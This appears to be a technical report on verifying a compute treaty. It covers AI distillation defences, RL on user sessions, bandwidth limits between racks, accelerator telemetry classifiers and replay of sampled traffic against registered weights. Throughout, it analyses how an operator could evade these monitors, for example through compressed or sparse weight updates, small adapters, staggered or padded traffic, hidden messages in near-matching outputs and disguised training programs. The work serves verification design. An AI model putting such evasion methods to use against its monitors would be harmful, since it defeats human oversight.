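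By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new methods had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. Much of this reduction seems to come from making the data harder to get. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes usage caps, bans, limits on moving Claude's reasoning between accounts, and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. A treaty verifier could not use most of these measures against an operator that runs its own model and can read all of the model's output.

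The classifier is more relevant. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying its false positive rate is less than 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how common distillation is. If the rate were exactly 0.1% of legitimate requests, one request in 10,000 was for distillation, and the classifier caught every one of those, it would still flag about ten legitimate requests for each distillation request. Investigators can narrow down the flagged requests with account records, as Anthropic did when it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

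A verifier would have much less evidence. An operator generating data with its own model needs no false accounts or stolen credit cards, and can write its prompts to resemble those of its customers. Anthropic was also trying to protect its own model, whereas under a treaty the company holding the records would be the suspect.

### Users' sessions as training data

The prompts can also come from real customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the users and kept exchanges to train their own models. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude later. Because the relayed answers both served users and supplied training data, no feature of the requests could have shown that they had only one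 of these purposes.

A company can do the same openly with its own model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' sessions. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users.
2. Software on the users' computers records how they respond, for example whether they keep an edit or complain about it.
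3. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
4. The trainer uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
5. If the new version passes a set of tests, it replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues keep it short to avoid training on sessions generated with outdated weights. This is reinforcement learning in which serving replaces separate rollout generation.

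The measured gains were modest. When versions of the model were compared on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These figures measure how well the model suits Cursor's customers and don't show that it could solve harder problems. But the method needs no extra generation, and the company can repeat it several times a day.

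At the example site, very little of this would be visible in the traffic. In five hours at the faster rate, the site generates about 1.3 trillion tokens while serving. If the trainer needed 5 billion of them, that would be about 0.4% of the output. At six bytes for each token and its probability, the trainer would receive 30 GB, an average of 1.7 MB a second from all 100 racks combined. The users' responses would arrive among the other data their software sends.

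The new weights are easier to notice because a full copy every five hours averages 75 MB a second into each rack, about 50 times the token flow. Sending only the changes would cut the average to 0.7 MB a second (half the token flow) if 0.62% of the weights changed, or to 2.4 MB a second if 2% changed. A company that regularly improves its product can also easily explain a new version every few hours.

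Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. If Cursor then waited longer between versions, the weight traffic would be even harder to find.

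## Setting bandwidth limits and choosing traffic features

A verifier who can't determine what a site's output is for can still restrict how much data moves between its racks. Scher and Thiergart, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin, propose bandwidth limits to prevent large training runs while permitting inference. These limits work even if the operator encrypts all the traffic between racks. For reinforcement learning, it is difficult to find a limit low enough to obstruct weight updates but high enough for serving.

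### The procedure

Setting a limit takes five steps:

1. Draw a boundary around a group of accelerators. The group should be large enough to serve permitted models efficiently but not much larger, because the limit has no effect on training inside it.
2. Measure how much traffic permitted inference sends across the boundary in each direction at the busiest times.
3. Estimate the traffic of the most economical training method that the treaty is meant to prevent, and set the limit far enough below it to make that training impractically slow.
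4. Decide on exceptions for legitimate transfers that exceed the limit, mainly model loads.
5. Test the limit with permitted workloads, prohibited ones and prohibited ones in disguise.

In Scher and Thiergart's Llama 3.1 example, serving needs 85 KB a second, while a training run with infrequent, compressed synchronization would need 13.1 MB a second. To slow that run about a hundredfold, they suggest a limit of 125 KB (one megabit) a second in each direction.

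The same method fails at the example site, where training with those savings needs only about nine times as much traffic as serving. Slowing training a hundredfold would require a limit of 134 KB a second, less than a tenth of what serving needs. Compressing the text could solve this, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a token could be compressed to less than one bit. At one bit per token, a rack would send 90 KB a second. But compression that strong would probably require a language model on each side of the boundary to predict the text.

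Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing the limit with network equipment that has a physical switch between slow and fast settings, which inspectors and security cameras can check. This equipment also has to be the only way for data to enter or leave the group. They point out that 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group to join a distributed training run, so they suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

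### An experiment with two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this system on two servers. Each had two NVIDIA A100 accelerators, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected them. A monitoring program on each server reported network traffic every 15 seconds. They measured these workloads:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
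| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Short video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Low-communication training | Spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, with no traffic in between |

One of their charts shows an average closer to 1 GB a second for ordinary training, and they base their 100,000-fold ratio on that figure.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two thresholds for alerts, a rate of 1 MB a second and a total of 2 GB in an hour. The hourly total is stricter for steady traffic because it averages 0.56 MB a second. It is also harder to evade, because an operator could send a burst between two 15-second readings without triggering the rate alert, but the data would still count toward the total. They also propose 1 MB a second as a hard limit, which would not depend on the timing of the readings.

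The low-communication test used DiLoCo. Two servers each trained their own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps, then exchanged the accumulated changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the spikes still triggered the alert.

Spreading out the spikes alone would not have hidden the DiLoCo run. At 2 GB a second, the ordinary run would have taken about 83 minutes to send 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run took as long, its 100 GB would average 20 MB a second, well above both thresholds. Also compressing the exchanges a hundredfold would have cut the total to 1 GB and the average to 0.2 MB a second, below both thresholds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their attempt at evasion naive and recommend harder tests.

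The experiment is also weak evidence about busy sites. In the comparison of text, images and video, the servers received one request every two seconds, whereas a rack at the example site can generate 720,000 tokens a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB a second for such a rack, which is above their 1 MB limit, so they let an operator negotiate a higher limit if it can show that its inference needs one.

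The training side of the experiment also differs from the example site, where each rack has its own copy of the model. In the ordinary runs, the two servers shared one copy, so they exchanged pieces of the weights as well as gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or low-rank adapters, and they warn that bandwidth limits may not work against either. Their monitor also ran on the prover's own computers, where the prover could easily falsify its readings. A treaty would need equipment that both sides had vetted, like the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe.

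### Low-communication pretraining

DiLoCo is one of several methods for pretraining over slow connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews its successors. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes one part of the model at a time while training continues, which would smooth out the spikes that Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies run at different speeds and on different chips. SparseLoCo compresses each exchange and adds what the compression left out to the next exchange. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, used SparseLoCo to compress their exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Their accelerators spent 94.5% of the time computing.

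Suppose the example site used the same compression on changes stored as 32-bit numbers:

671 × 10⁹ × 4 bytes ÷ 146 ≈ 18 GB per exchange

With a limit of 10 MB a second, the transfer takes 31 minutes. If the racks synchronize every 500 steps and a step takes ten seconds, they have 83 minutes between exchanges, so the limit doesn't slow the run. At 1 MB a second, the transfer takes 5.1 hours, and the run takes 3.7 times as long. The calculation assumes that a central server averages the changes from all the racks and returns the result at the same level of compression.

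But training this way is less efficient even when the network keeps up, because copies that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In Rahman's simulations, two separate clusters together achieve 80% of the efficiency of a single site, 34 achieve 37%, and 101 achieve 26%. With one copy per rack, the example site would have about 100 copies, so a pretraining run might take four times as long as usual under a 10 MB limit and 14 times as long under a 1 MB limit.

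These estimates are rough. The efficiency loss in Rahman shrinks as models grow, which would help the operator, but the simulated clusters synchronize about every 19 steps instead of every 500. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment on a 1.1-billion-parameter model in which synchronizing every 500 steps gave worse results than synchronizing every 125. Still, ordinary pretraining would be more than 13,000 times slower under the 10 MB limit, because every ten-second step would need a 37-hour transfer. Low-communication methods would avoid nearly all of that delay.

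Rahman's main scenario shows how little bandwidth a determined developer might need. It assumes a home internet speed of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second and clusters of at most 16 H100 accelerators, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. The simulator predicts that a developer could reach 10²⁴ operations within two years with two such clusters and $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 clusters and about $31 million. These are extrapolations from smaller published experiments, though Rahman says they are typically pessimistic about performance at larger scales.

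*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that network restrictions are of "increasingly questionable" use because large-scale training can now run on a hundredth of the bandwidth. That saving alone would not defeat a limit at the example site, because it would leave 1.34 GB a second of gradient traffic, more than 900 times what serving needs. The limit becomes weak when an operator combines infrequent synchronization with strong compression.

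An operator could also split one large model across many racks by layer, with each rack passing intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that their limit of 125 KB a second would hold training done this way to 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the results were compressed a hundredfold. Llama 3.1 trained on 2.6 million tokens a second. With the same compression, a limit of 10 MB a second would allow 100,000 tokens a second, only 26 times slower than Llama's training. Raising the limit to suit a modern rack therefore weakens it against this method as well.

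### What a limit does to reinforcement learning

The generation servers need weight updates, so a limit on incoming traffic determines how often they can receive them. For one rack at the example site:

| Update | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1.342 TB | 37 hours | 15.5 days |
| Changes after up to eight steps (2% of weights) | 43 GB | 72 minutes | 12 hours |
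| Full update compressed 100-fold | 13.4 GB | 22 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Small low-rank adapter | 1.34 GB | 2.2 minutes | 22 minutes |

A limit of either 10 MB or 1 MB a second would stop an operator from sending full weights every few minutes, but not from sending only the changes. At 10 MB a second, the changes from eight ten-minute steps take 72 minutes to send, less than the 80 minutes the steps take to run. At 1 MB a second, the operator would have to lengthen each step to about 90 minutes, as long as the longest iteration in RollArt's production run. The 1 MB limit would also slow honest serving to about 70% of its full speed, so 10 MB is the more realistic choice for this site. The 10 MB limit leaves ample room for rollouts, which take up to 4.3 MB a second per rack.

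The trainer is more vulnerable to a bandwidth limit. If it occupied 17 racks that synchronized in the ordinary way, each gradient exchange would take 37 hours. The racks could instead use Miahi and Belilovsky's method and exchange only the significant changes every eight steps. By the earlier estimate, each rack would then send 156 GB per exchange, which takes 4.3 hours at 10 MB a second. Each step would have to last about 33 minutes for the run to avoid waiting for the network.

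The operator could avoid the exchange by putting the whole trainer in one rack. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the Adam optimizer's state, so the example model needs 10.7 TB. A rack of 72 NVIDIA B200 accelerators, with 192 GB each, has 13.8 TB. This seems feasible but tight, because training also has to store intermediate results.

The example run from the section on definitions would need only one trainer rack, though it exceeds MIRI's post-training limit if generation counts. By MIRI's figures, 72 accelerators as fast as an H100 could do the run's 4.4 × 10²² operations of gradient work in about a week at full speed. At 40% of full speed, Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure for training, it would take about 18 days. Five generation racks could produce the 2 trillion tokens in six and a half days at the faster rate. If those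 racks discarded the unused rollouts before sending the rest, the trainer would receive about 2 MB a second over a week.

Six racks could therefore complete a prohibited run in one to three weeks without exceeding 10 MB a second at any boundary. The bandwidth limit would make it harder to combine all 100 racks in one run, but it would not keep a run below the treaty's compute limit.

### Honest inference that exceeds the limit

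Model loads are the most obvious problem, since a rack can't wait 37 hours every time the operator changes models. Scher and Thiergart suggest switching to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But an operator could use the fast period for anything, including exchanging gradients between trainer racks. It would be safer to allow only incoming data and to cap its total at the size of one model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a stricter alternative, in which the operator first loads the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts. The server sends them to the rack at full speed only after the verifier confirms that they are permitted. This would prevent the operator from using the exception to load unapproved weight updates.

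Agents can exceed the limit with text alone. In the earlier example of a programming task that resends its whole history at every turn, a rack generating at full speed takes in 36 MB a second. The operator could comply by storing the histories inside the rack and sending only the new text.

Some serving systems also move cached context (stored intermediate results) between racks. This cache has to cross the boundary if one rack processes a prompt and another generates the answer. Its size per token depends on the model's design. The median request on the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied was about 70,000 tokens. If the cache took up 70 KB per token, a request of that length would need 4.9 GB, which would take about eight minutes to move at 10 MB a second, far too long for a user to wait. An operator could keep each conversation on one rack, but this would make the system less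 flexible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests did not cover caching.

A model that occupies several racks is a harder case. The example model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, explains that long prompts force operators to split a model among more accelerators, and shows a layout with the experts on different trays of one rack. In that layout, the heavy traffic stays inside the boundary. If the experts were in different racks, each token's intermediate results would have to cross the boundary at layer after layer. At 8 KB per token, the figure for Upstage's model, a single crossing for every token would take 5.9 GB a second, almost 600 times the limit. The verifier could draw the boundary around several racks instead, but the operator could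 then fit a larger trainer inside it.

Video input is the hardest to accommodate because it travels in the same direction as weight updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested models that generate video, but not models that take video as input. A compressed stream might take 5 megabits a second, so 16 streams would use up the limit of 10 MB a second. A rack processing 1,000 streams at once would need 625 MB a second. Under a limit that high, an operator could send a full update in 36 minutes or a compressed one in 21 seconds.

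Scher and Thiergart consider restricting only what a model generates, so that it could accept images and video but produce only text. That would suit a treaty focused on gradient synchronization, since every rack has to send gradients out. It would work poorly against reinforcement learning, because generation servers mainly need to receive weights. Their suggestion of keeping most groups text-only and watching the others more closely might be better.

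All of these needs are likely to grow. SiliconANGLE's *D-Matrix introduces AI network accelerator card for ultra-low-latency inference* (2025) reports that data centers increasingly spread models over several machines for inference, which requires fast connections between them. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) says that network bandwidth doubles roughly every two years. Both sources promote networking products, but the estimates for text have also risen. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure for tokens per accelerator is about 30 times the one that Scher and Thiergart used less than two years earlier. After another increase of that size, text alone would need 43 MB a second per rack. A limit at that level would let a compressed update through in about five minutes.

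### Ranking the features of traffic

A verifier who measures traffic can also look for patterns in traffic that stays below the limit. The table ranks five features by how well they separate a generation rack in a reinforcement learning run from a serving rack, starting with the best.

| Feature | Reinforcement learning | Serving | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume entering the rack over several hours | 2.2 GB/s with full updates every ten minutes; about 28 MB/s or less with compressed ones | Mostly text, often a few MB/s | Adapters and infrequent updates fall below the text; video and agents raise the normal level |
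| Frequency of model loading | Every few minutes to every few hours | When the operator restarts a rack or changes models | Compressed updates are too small to resemble loads; some products get new weights every few hours |
| Simultaneous delivery to many racks | Every generation rack needs the same update | Requests differ from rack to rack | The operator can stagger deliveries; a new product version also goes to every rack |
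| Regularity | Updates recur after a set number of training steps | User requests are irregular, but automated jobs repeat | The operator can add random delays or send updates continuously |
| Direction | Weights come in and rollouts go out | Prompts and models come in and answers go out | The pattern is the same in both |

Volume ranks first because reducing it can have drawbacks for the operator. Changing the timing or route of an update has almost none, but sending less data in total requires compression, less frequent updates or an adapter that restricts what the model can learn. Compression alone has few drawbacks, so even measuring volume only detects operators who have not made much effort.

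Direction ranks last here, although it still helps to tell a trainer rack's gradient synchronization from a model load.

Combining features helps more than measuring any one precisely. Suppose the verifier records each rack's incoming traffic for a day and subtracts an allowance for text. A rack that receives a 13.4 GB update every ten minutes takes in about 1.9 TB of extra data a day, compared with 124 GB of text at 1.44 MB a second. If 83 racks all have nearly the same excess, user traffic is rarely that even, and staggering the deliveries would not hide the pattern. The operator could respond by sending a different amount of meaningless data to each rack, but under a strict limit this padding would use up bandwidth the run needs for updates.

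### Measurements from the accelerators

If a bandwidth limit pushes the trainer into a single rack, the verifier needs a way to detect training inside that rack. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to do this with nine readings that NVIDIA accelerators already report, including power use, temperature, memory use and data transfer. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs and trained a program to classify half-minute stretches, which it did with 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else.

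Rahman and Tajdari's list of workloads does not include reinforcement learning. Of their 867 training runs, 180 were ordinary supervised training, 72 trained copies of a model on several accelerators, 152 shared one model among several accelerators, 42 used low-rank adapters, and 421 were attempts to disguise the training. The runs used at most eight accelerators in one machine, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once.

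The test most similar to reinforcement learning ran 2 to 20 times as much inference as training on the same accelerators. A classifier trained without any disguised runs detected only 52% to 60% of this activity. It detected 87% on average after training on other disguises, and 100% after training on this one. These results are encouraging for detecting runs that alternate between generation and training on the same accelerators, although real rollouts may produce different readings.

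When generation has its own servers, even a perfect classifier would label them as inference, because they never perform a backward pass. It could still find the trainer, which in the six-rack run would mean picking out 72 accelerators among 7,200. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples as training, which would be roughly 220 accelerators at the example site in any half-minute. A verifier would therefore have to look for a rack in which nearly every accelerator was flagged for days.

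An operator could try to evade detection by training adapters among large amounts of inference. Rahman and Tajdari designed such a disguise with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. The improved classifier, which had not seen the disguise before, detected only 43% of it. The readings also come from the prover's own chips, so the method works only if the hardware prevents the prover from falsifying them.

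An external sensor would remove the need to rely on the chip's own reports. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, using a probe that measures electrical current 10 million times a second. Its classifier separated training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training was especially easy to recognize during updates by the optimizer, the program that applies gradients to the weights. In a run with separate pools, these updates happen only on the trainer's accelerators, so a probe on a generation server would record inference.

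## Replaying sampled traffic against registered weights

Replay indicates which model a rack is running, whereas byte counts and power readings indicate only what kind of work it is doing. The verifier picks some of the site's recorded outputs and has them recomputed with the model that the operator declared. If the results match, the declared model produced those outputs. An operator then gains little by compressing or delaying weight updates, because a single output from altered weights is a violation, no matter how few bytes the change took.

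The method needs a record of the traffic that the prover cannot change afterward, and a list of permitted models.

### From the cable to a verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft in which Cankaya proposes registering models, follows one request through such a system:

1. The request enters a group of accelerators through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes the passing packets in groups, without interpreting them.
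2. A passive glass splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent the verifier nothing else.
3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a secured room inside the prover's data center.
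5. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three sets of machines check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the declared model on the recorded input. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
7. The machines compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, it need contain no more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

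The rerun can use ordinary, untrusted accelerators. A small, simple device gives them the input but withholds the prover's claimed output, so a compromised accelerator can't just copy it.

A check can fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the recomputed output differs, the prover may have lied about the workload, but a technical fault is also possible, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the machines produce different results from each other.

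Storage is manageable. At two bytes per token, the example site's output takes up about 4.5 petabytes a year. The usual streaming format would need a hundred times as much space, but the prover can store only the tokens if its software can regenerate the formatting exactly.

Where the taps go matters more. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of tapping a data center's links to the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the data center's, and considers traffic inside the site harder to tap. The draft suggests placing taps around groups of a few hundred accelerators, or about four racks at the example site, so a small reinforcement learning run could stay inside one group without sending a rollout past a tap. With a tap on every rack, as assumed here, any rollout sent to a trainer in another rack passes at least one tap.

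### Why rollouts fail and synthetic data passes

The trusted loading server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose controls only the weights that a rack starts with. An operator could still hide changes in other incoming data, for example by disguising a low-rank adapter as a batch of images. Cankaya and colleagues treat messages hidden in prompts as unconstrained, because users can type or upload anything. Replay would catch such an adapter later, when the rack used it to produce an answer.

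Suppose the operator of the example site registers its model and then starts a reinforcement learning run. The first batch of rollouts comes from the registered weights and passes. The trainer then sends an update, and the next batch comes from unregistered weights. When the secured machines rerun one of those rollouts with the registered model, the result differs.

The difference may be small, since one update changes well under 1% of the stored values in some models. But rollouts are long, and if the new weights changed one token choice in a thousand, a rollout of 32,000 tokens would contain about 32 mismatches. The chance of seeing no mismatches would be around 10⁻¹⁴.

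This works only if both sides fix in advance the random numbers used to choose tokens. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so an operator who could choose the random numbers afterward could find ones that make the registered model produce almost any text.

The operator could try to register every version of the weights, but if each training step takes ten minutes, that means 144 registrations a day. If the verifier approved them automatically, the rule would restrict nothing, and if each one needed a round of safety tests, the run would stall.

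A better evasion is to keep the generation servers on the registered weights and update only the trainer's copy. All the rollouts then pass, but they become more outdated with every step. Gao and colleagues tested lags of only up to six versions, so it isn't clear how far a run could get this way. If the trainer is on a monitored rack, the operator still has a problem, because the finished weights have to leave that rack and no registered model could have produced them as output.

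Synthetic data passes without any evasion, because a registered model really did write it.

Unlike a network tap, the secured room gives the verifier access to the plaintext. Cankaya's draft would let inspection software, including AI agents that judge what a workload was for, read the sampled text there. The verifier could also recheck old records with better software, so an operator would have to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet. A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that such agents would flag many innocent workloads, and that a cheating prover could use the false alarms to persuade the verifier to ignore them. The objection seems right for synthetic data, since the text can look the same whatever its purpose.

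### How many outputs to check

Replaying everything would take a second data center. Sampling is far cheaper. If the verifier checks each output with probability *p* and the operator has produced *n* false ones, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With one output in a thousand sampled and a thousand false outputs, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Cankaya's draft uses the same formula, but with *p* as the share of outputs that are false and *n* as the number of checks. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of its outputs, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of exposing it, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of outputs, so a site ten times as large needs no more checks to detect the same share of false outputs with the same confidence.

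A reinforcement learning run has to produce so many rollouts that very light sampling is enough to catch it. The example run's 2 trillion tokens make 62.5 million rollouts if each has 32,000 tokens. If the verifier checked only one output in ten million, it would have a 99.8% chance of catching the run. Running slowly would not help the operator either. If the operator limited the run to 0.1% of the site's output, generating the tokens would take 321 days, and ten checks a day over that time would have a 96% chance of catching it.

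The formula assumes that every check of a false output exposes it. If a check worked only half the time, the 63% in the first example would fall to 39%.

Accidental mismatches are a more awkward problem. If a hardware fault or software bug made one legitimate output in 10,000 fail, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating or a stray bit flip caused it. Cheating becomes safe if the verifier excuses mismatches too readily, but treating every mismatch as a violation will soon make the treaty collapse. The draft leaves it to the negotiators to devise a procedure for distinguishing errors from cheating.

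### Reproducing an output exactly

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different results from one run to the next, and a prover can use this to explain away a mismatch.

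Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that nearly all of this variation is predictable. The experiments used unmodified versions of two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving
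- the way the operator divides the model among accelerators
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the operator has to log one extra number per pass. The experiments covered several large mixture-of-experts models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Their software used atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order is effectively random and can't be recovered from any log. For one 8-billion-parameter model, using a different routine for the same job removed the problem, so a treaty could probably just forbid atomic additions in serving software.

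The verifier doesn't need the prover's chips either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA accelerators on ordinary processors and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the feed-forward blocks, which make up about half of such a model's layers, it reproduced every intermediate number from four types of accelerator. In an attention block with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers.

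The emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and only models in which every token passes through all the weights. It therefore does not cover the mixture-of-experts model at the example site, though Cankaya expects that extending it to such models would need no new kinds of arithmetic. Neither the experiments nor the emulator included the backward pass, which is a larger gap for the present purpose. Training software also uses atomic additions in more places, so a verifier could not yet replay a declared training run in the same way.

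Replaying traffic takes little compute at these sampling rates. In Cankaya's example, checking 3,200 exchanges averaging 6,000 tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, gives a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records. The check would take about three server processors a full day, or perhaps 30 with the emulator's overhead.

Exact matching also limits what an operator can hide inside honest-looking answers. If the verifier accepts near matches, the operator can encode a secret message, such as a compressed batch of rollouts, by choosing among the acceptable variants. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists measures that would probably make covert training infeasible with current algorithms, including recomputation that leaves less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for such messages. At the example site, 0.01% of the token traffic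 is about 1.2 GB a day, so smuggling out the 200 billion tokens that the example run trains on would take around 11 months.

Accepting near matches is especially risky with reinforcement learning, because the first few updates barely change the model, so a loose threshold could pass rollouts from the early versions. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that in systems combining several models and tools, the choice of threshold limits what checking can establish more than the number of samples does. Its protocol works only if the prover fixed the threshold before producing the output, since a prover who could set it afterward would pick one that the output passes.

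Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* objects that developers would have to redesign their models and the surrounding software to remove every source of randomness and irregular timing. The objection has some force, because an accelerator's cable carries remote logins, file transfers and messages between scheduling programs as well as prompts and answers. Cankaya's draft asks readers how much of this traffic an operator could realistically make reproducible. A chip's temperature reading, for example, can't be recomputed, so the treaty would have to limit how many such readings leave the rack.

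Lucid Computing is developing an alternative to replay that limits traffic to each rack and sends requests to racks at random. The company concedes that replay, if implemented correctly, can give stronger guarantees. Its design targets the pretraining of models larger than today's and would do little against reinforcement learning. Random routing wouldn't help because a weight update is useful to whichever generation rack receives it, and the proposed cap of 125 MB a second would let a 13.4 GB update through in under two minutes.

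### Secrets and disguised programs

Replay requires the prover to bring its weights, its code and its users' conversations into a room with the verifier's machines. Lucid Computing considers securing that room the most critical obstacle.

Cankaya replies in a draft that the machines stay inside the prover's building, that the prover sees a copy of every bit that leaves, and that the prover's own equipment re-sends the signal to remove messages hidden in its timing or light. Combined with shielding and jamming, these measures might limit hidden leaks to about one kilobit per second. At that rate, copying out the example model at one byte per weight would take 170 years.

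Weights are the easiest secret to protect this way because they are so large. But a kilobit a second is still almost 11 MB a day, enough for a detailed description of a new training method or many private conversations. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter for the secured room, and proposes guarding it much more strictly than the rest of the site. This is more feasible than for a whole data center because the room may hold only three racks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends similar partitions and one-way links to protect models from hostile states, and judges that such facilities can be built today with proven technology. Those facilities have one owner, though, while the secured room has to work for two parties who each suspect the other's machines.

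Chips with built-in secure modes could also keep the data private. But according to the report of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, these modes require trust in the manufacturer, give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Even if nothing leaks, an operator could disguise a training step by declaring it under an innocent name. A training step is a program with an input and an output, so recomputation would reproduce it perfectly. A verifier who could read the code might still misjudge it, because the operator can write it obscurely. Rice's theorem also rules out any method that correctly classifies the behavior of every possible program.

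The verifier can register programs as well as weights. The secured machines then only have to check that a program is on the list, not decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model. A reviewer still has to examine each program once, but can insist on clear code and reject anything they don't understand. Operators change their serving software often, and they would need approval for each new version.

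### Compartmentalized workloads

A state might refuse to let foreign machines run its code under any conditions. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a test that doesn't depend on reading the code. They argue that inference naturally splits into small separate computations, while frontier training can't be split this way.

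The definition starts from a frozen set of weights and code, which the prover commits to with a hash. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs, each with an input *x* and an output *y*, such that:

- every *x* is smaller than a chosen limit
- every *y* is smaller than a second limit
- producing *y* from *x* and the frozen files takes no more than a set amount of computation

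Because these are limits on size and effort, the prover can own the replay machine. The verifier compares hashes of the machine's inputs and outputs with hashes of the tapped traffic, without learning what the program does.

Serving fits easily because a request with a million tokens of context needs only about 2 MB of input and, at the example site, takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations to process. Reproducing the result of a pretraining run on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input and a few million times as much computation.

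If an operator cut the run into steps, each with no more text than one long request, each step's input would still have to include the full training state, because each step continues from where the last one stopped. For a large model, that state (the current weights and the optimizer's records) is 10 to 20 TB, so the operator would have to compress it by a factor of 5 to 10 million to fit the 2 MB limit.

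Reinforcement learning is a harder test because a generation server needs only the new weights, which can be small. The table shows what a replay machine at the example site would need besides the frozen model to reproduce one rollout or training step.

| Extra input | Size | Multiple of the 2 MB limit |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of a million tokens | 2 MB | 1 |
| An adapter with 0.1% as many weights as the model | 1.34 GB | 670 |
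| Changed weights after one update | 13 GB | about 6,700 |
| Changed weights after up to eight steps (2%) | 43 GB | about 21,000 |
| Changed weights late in a long run (5% to 30%) | 107 to 644 GB | 54,000 to 320,000 |
| The full training state | 10.7 TB | about 5 million |

Sparse updates lose much of their advantage under replay. Each output must be reproducible from the frozen files and its input, so the input must include every change since the run began, not just those since the last update. Splitting an update among thousands of small inputs wouldn't help either, because no computation may keep anything from the previous one.

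Adapters don't grow, so they are the better way around the limit, and they can be much smaller than the one in the table. Two megabytes holds a million 16-bit weights, enough for rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind, on about 70 matrices of 7,000 by 7,000. An operator could attach an adapter of this size to every prompt and stay roughly within the limit.

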